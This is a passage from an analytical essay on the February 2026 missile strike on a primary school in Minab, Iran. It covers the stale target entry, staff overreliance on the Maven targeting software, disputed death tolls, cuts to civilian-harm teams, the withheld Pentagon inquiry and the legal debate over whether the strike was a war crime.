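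Jenks and Roff would extend criminal liability to the officials who review and approve AI-enabled weapons. If violations caused by an approved weapon were objectively foreseeable, those officials would be liable instead of the commander. The officials have months to study test results, while the commander may have minutes, so it makes sense to expect more of them. But the proposal would be unfair to an official who approved a detector for open country and never learned that a headquarters was using it in a town. Each approval would also need clear written conditions, because otherwise a court couldn't tell whether the approval or the later use was at fault.

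## The Minab school strike of February 2026

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The building had once been part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), and the American target database still listed it as military. Officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon inquiry say some staff had expected the Maven Smart System to warn them about old records. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), written by Bloomberg reporters and published in the Los Angeles Times, gives the fullest account of the inquiry.

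### How the school stayed on the target list

The Iranians separated the school building from the base between 2013 and 2016. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis that draws on satellite images and press reports, describes a new fence, three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. The watchtowers were gone, and the school had had an online presence for years. A commercial satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings, according to the Los Angeles Times.

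In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a system not connected to the main target database. According to press reports summarised by The Decoder, staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry, and the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If that age is right, the imagery dated from about 2019, when the school was already open and its playground painted, so its age can't fully explain the mistake. Either the picture was too poor to show the playground, or nobody looked at it closely.

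In late February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault, and planners looked for strikes that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. The IRGC's navy was a high priority. The Minab entry went into Maven with other possible targets and came out as a recommended target for the first day. Officials told Bloomberg that preparing target lists had taken staff hours in earlier wars, and that Maven reduced much of that work to several minutes. Officers at Central Command reportedly produced the coordinates from the Defense Intelligence Agency's old classification without checking it against current images.

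American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They had hit 5,500 by 11 March, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), so the first day's pace was more than double the average for the first 12 days.

Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the school during morning lessons. Bloomberg reports two missiles and Just Security reports three. After the first impact, the principal reportedly moved the pupils to a prayer room and called their parents to collect them, and the next missile hit that room. According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, UN investigators concluded that the school itself was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile aimed at the base next door.

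### Why the death tolls differ

Published death tolls range from just over 150 to about 180. Many of the higher figures date from the first two weeks. On 11 March The New York Times (2026) cited Iranian officials as saying at least 175 people had died, and OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) gave at least 165. Early figures like these may include missing people or people whom officials counted twice. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) still gave about 180 in May.

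By then the prosecutor in Minab had announced a final toll of 156. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) breaks this down into 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a technician from a nearby clinic and a teacher's unborn child. The pupils were 73 boys and 47 girls, although many reports call the place a girls' school. Independent investigators counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). The UN mission counts at least 178 dead from Minab and a second strike together, 22 of them at the second site, which leaves at least 156 for Minab.

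Some of the remaining differences come from definitions. A count of pupils can be lower than a count of children, and some counts would leave out the unborn child or the technician, who didn't work at the school. There is still no final count that all sides accept.

### What is established and what rests on unnamed officials

The building's conversion is well established, because anyone can check it on commercial satellite images. The evidence that an American missile hit it is also strong. Munitions experts identified Tomahawk parts among the fragments, and the United States is the only country in the war known to use that missile. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump first blamed Iran, and in July he said he did not think anybody would ever be able to say what happened.

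Anonymous officials are the source for most of what the public knows about the targeting process, including the old database entry, the 2019 note, the time pressure and the reliance on Maven. The New York Times, CNN and Bloomberg published broadly consistent accounts between March and September, which makes the outline credible. But the three outlets may have spoken to some of the same people, so their accounts can't safely be treated as independent.

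The number of missiles, the exact toll and the legal classification of the strike remain in dispute. So does the part that software played.

### The warning that staff expected

Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command personnel had expected Maven to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence about possible targets. It isn't clear why they expected this. Palantir replied in the Los Angeles Times that it isn't responsible for the data in the system or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data. They added that users' understanding of such tools often comes to differ from the contract terms.

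Palantir's answer reasonably states who had to keep the records accurate, but it doesn't explain what the staff had seen on the screen, or heard in training, that led them to expect a warning. If a system shows more than 150 sources in a single, tidy display, a user could easily assume that something has compared them. Just Security makes the related point that the software wouldn't have created the error but may have made an old classification look as though confident analysis supported it.

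Earlier reporting had blamed people. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* pointed out that comparing old and recent satellite pictures would have shown the new walls and entrance, and that it was unclear whether anyone had asked for such a comparison. The two explanations are compatible, because a false belief about what software checks is a human mistake that people would not have made without the software.

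CNN's reporting is harder to reconcile with Bloomberg's. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored repeated warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Both reports could be true if the alerts appeared in a different program, or if the people who skipped them were not those who later relied on Maven. Publishing the inquiry would probably settle this. The answer also matters for liability, because an officer who dismissed an alert knew of a risk that an officer who never saw one may not have considered.

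Defense One blames speed, arguing that Maven lets targeting move faster than people can validate the steps. This helps explain why nobody caught the error in February, but not why staff didn't correct the entry in the years before, when they had time. The Decoder also reports that Anthropic's Claude model suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Defense One's account of Claude's role contradicts that, and no public information connects the model to the Minab entry.

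### What Palantir changed afterwards

Since the strike, Palantir has added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for anything that would disqualify it, and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new functions have already caught some anomalies.

Staff who expect Maven to check old records are therefore closer to being right than they were in February. But no test results are public, and the few anomalies the software has caught don't show how many it missed. It also can't find a contradiction in a system it doesn't search. If the new functions cover only the databases Maven already used, they would still miss a note like the one from 2019, though they might flag the age of the imagery. A lawyer can ask the test team to put 50 entries known to be out of date into a practice copy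 of the database and count how many the software flags. Until someone runs this test, the new functions could increase overreliance, because staff now have more reason to think the software will catch what they miss.

### The cuts to civilian-protection staff

After the 2021 drone strike in Kabul, the Biden administration built up teams at the Pentagon and the military commands to reduce civilian harm. These teams map the civilians around a target, assess who is likely to be there and propose less dangerous ways to strike. Congress had also created a Pentagon office for this purpose.

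Hegseth dismantled most of the military's civilian-harm program. Headcount across several teams fell by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one, according to the Los Angeles Times. Air Force Times, citing Politico, reports a cut of about 90 per cent at the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Nobody from the civilian-harm teams reviewed the Minab site, which officials attributed partly to the cuts and partly to a decision not to involve the group in planning. Such reviews had become routine, though they weren't mandatory.

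A review would have had a good chance of saving the school, though nobody can show that it would have. Mapping civilian life around a naval base means looking for places such as schools, and this one had painted walls and an online presence. But ten specialists would have had about 100 targets each from the first day's list alone, so they might have examined only the sites where the file already mentioned civilians. The team's size would also have made no difference if the planners had left it out. Restoring the posts would therefore help only if planners also have to send targets to the team.

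DeCamp reports that Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, cited the cuts in a September resolution to impeach Hegseth. Central Command says it is working on civilian-harm mitigation, and it held a symposium on the subject in October.

### The unpublished inquiry

Bloomberg reported that some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible. In March, Hegseth announced a formal command investigation led by a general from outside Central Command, according to Fox News. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress on 19 May that the investigation was "coming to an end".

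A separate intelligence review stalled, according to CNN reporting relayed in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, adds from the same report that staff finished the first two phases of the damage assessment within a week, but that the Pentagon never authorised the third, which was meant to identify what had led to the strike.

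In July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of its investigation into the strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). By mid-October the Pentagon had not published them, and there appeared to be no public report of anyone facing discipline. Officials had said for months that the investigation was nearly complete, while the Pentagon publicly maintained that it was continuing. Hegseth's advisers intended to hold the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

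The House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of its completion. That deadline is weak because it doesn't start while the Pentagon calls the investigation unfinished. The Senate's draft would also compel the report's release.

### Breach of the law or war crime

In September the UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, specifically an indiscriminate attack that killed civilians. The mission found in its report (A/HRC/63/61) that the failure to update the database and confirm the target "went beyond mere negligence". The Times of Israel's *UN mission* quotes the mission as writing that the United States struck while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and acted recklessly. The full report, which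 also covers Iran's crackdown on protesters, draws on 73 interviews as well as images and expert advice. Shalev reports that the mission wrote to Washington three times and got no reply.

The Pentagon declined to comment on an outside organisation's report. A White House spokeswoman said that the Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict, according to The Business Times' *UN mission cites possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The State Department gave the findings no credibility. None of the three said whether anyone had verified the building.

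Just Security, working from the preliminary inquiry, agrees that the United States appears to have broken the duty to verify, because the base was a fixed site, American intelligence could observe it, and unclassified images showed the school. But it disagrees about the war crime, which it considers unlikely under the Rome Statute because nobody in the targeting chain appears to have known that the building was a school.

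The disagreement is partly about which state of mind is enough. The mission accepted recklessness, while Just Security applied the Rome Statute's stricter requirement of intent and knowledge. They also considered different offences. The Statute contains no separate crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, so the mission's finding wouldn't translate directly into a charge at the ICC. An attacker who hasn't checked what a building is can't claim to have directed the attack at a military objective, so even a precise strike on one chosen building can be "indiscriminate", though some lawyers may object to that use of the term.

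The mission's argument is weakest where it moves from the state's awareness to an individual's. It wrote that "the US" was aware of the risk, but a criminal court would have to find that a particular officer was. An officer could know that target databases contain some old entries without suspecting this one. Still, that general awareness counts for more when the target list is long. If, for illustration, one entry in 200 were out of date, a list of 1,000 targets would contain about five wrong ones, and a commander who knew the rate could expect to hit some of them. CNN's account of ignored alerts would strengthen the mission's case considerably if it is right and prosecutors could identify who ignored them.

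Just Security also doubts that command responsibility applies, because there is no evidence that anyone warned commanders about the building. But it uses the Statute's test for civilian superiors, which is conscious disregard of clear information. Military commanders face the lower "should have known" standard, which weakens the argument, although a prosecutor would still need to prove an underlying crime by a subordinate.

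It considers dereliction of duty under American military law a more realistic charge, because prosecutors wouldn't have to prove intent to hit a school. But they would have to connect the failure to an individual, and the charge applies only to people subject to military law. It normally wouldn't cover a civilian analyst who left the entry unchanged or an official who demanded the pace.

According to Just Security, the attackers may have broken the duty of constant care again with the later missiles if someone knew the result of the first impact before launching the next one, or if the planners had programmed all of them without a pause to check the result.

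### Where a lawyer's question could have helped

American doctrine places a judge advocate at each level of the targeting process. No public account appears to describe what the lawyers who dealt with the Minab file saw or asked. If the file listed the building as an IRGC naval facility and the lawyer accepted that, the advice could have been wrong even if the legal reasoning was faultless. The same error would probably have led to a low estimate of civilian harm.

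The table takes the reported failures in order.

| Link in the chain | Question | Who could answer | Within the lawyer's reach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The database entry stayed the same after the base and school separated | "When did anyone last look at this building, and can I see the image?" | Imagery analyst, Defense Intelligence Agency | Yes |
| The 2019 note was in an unconnected system | "Who keeps notes on these sites outside the target database?" | Intelligence staff with access to that system | Only if someone knew of the system |
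| Staff expected Maven to flag old records | "Show me an old record that Maven has flagged." | Palantir's staff at the headquarters, database manager | Yes, before the operation |
| Officials reportedly skipped alerts | "Which targets have open alerts, and who decided to proceed?" | Target-development staff | Yes, if the lawyer knew about the alerts |
| The administration wanted an overwhelming first day | "Which fixed sites can wait for a new image?" | Operational commander | Partly: the lawyer could advise, but not change the order |
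| Nobody reviewed the civilian surroundings | "Who has mapped the civilians near this base?" | The command's remaining civilian-harm specialist | Partly: the lawyer could ask, but not restore the staff |
| More than one missile hit the school | "Will anyone look between impacts?" | Mission planners, launch crews | During planning only |

The question of when the target was last observed had the best chance of exposing the error. A lawyer with 1,000 files can't ask this about each one, but can ask the staff to sort all the fixed targets by the date of their latest image, oldest first. A seven-year-old image should have appeared near the top, and an analyst could then have opened a current image and seen a playground. The sort would have failed if the database recorded only the date of the last edit.

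Asking about Maven would not by itself have identified the school, but it could have corrected the belief that software was already checking the records. Palantir has employees at Central Command's headquarters in Tampa who keep the software running, and they were the people best placed to answer. If they had given the answer the company gave after the strike, the staff would have known that they had to check the records themselves.

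Asking why fixed sites had to be struck so quickly would have tested the need for haste. The planners wanted to hit the IRGC's navy before it could respond, and although a naval building can't move, its crews and boats can. That might justify striking the occupied parts of the base in the first hour, but it is a much weaker reason to strike every building in an old outline of the compound before anyone has looked at a recent picture.

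A lawyer in the strike cell in 2026 could not have addressed every cause of the harm. The lawyer could not have made an intelligence agency correct its entry in 2016, or known about an analyst's 2019 note unless somebody mentioned it. Nor could the lawyer have refused the administration's demand for an overwhelming assault or rehired the civilian-harm team. If the planners had programmed the missiles to arrive in succession and assigned nobody to watch the site, advice given after the first impact would have come too late to protect the pupils in the prayer room.
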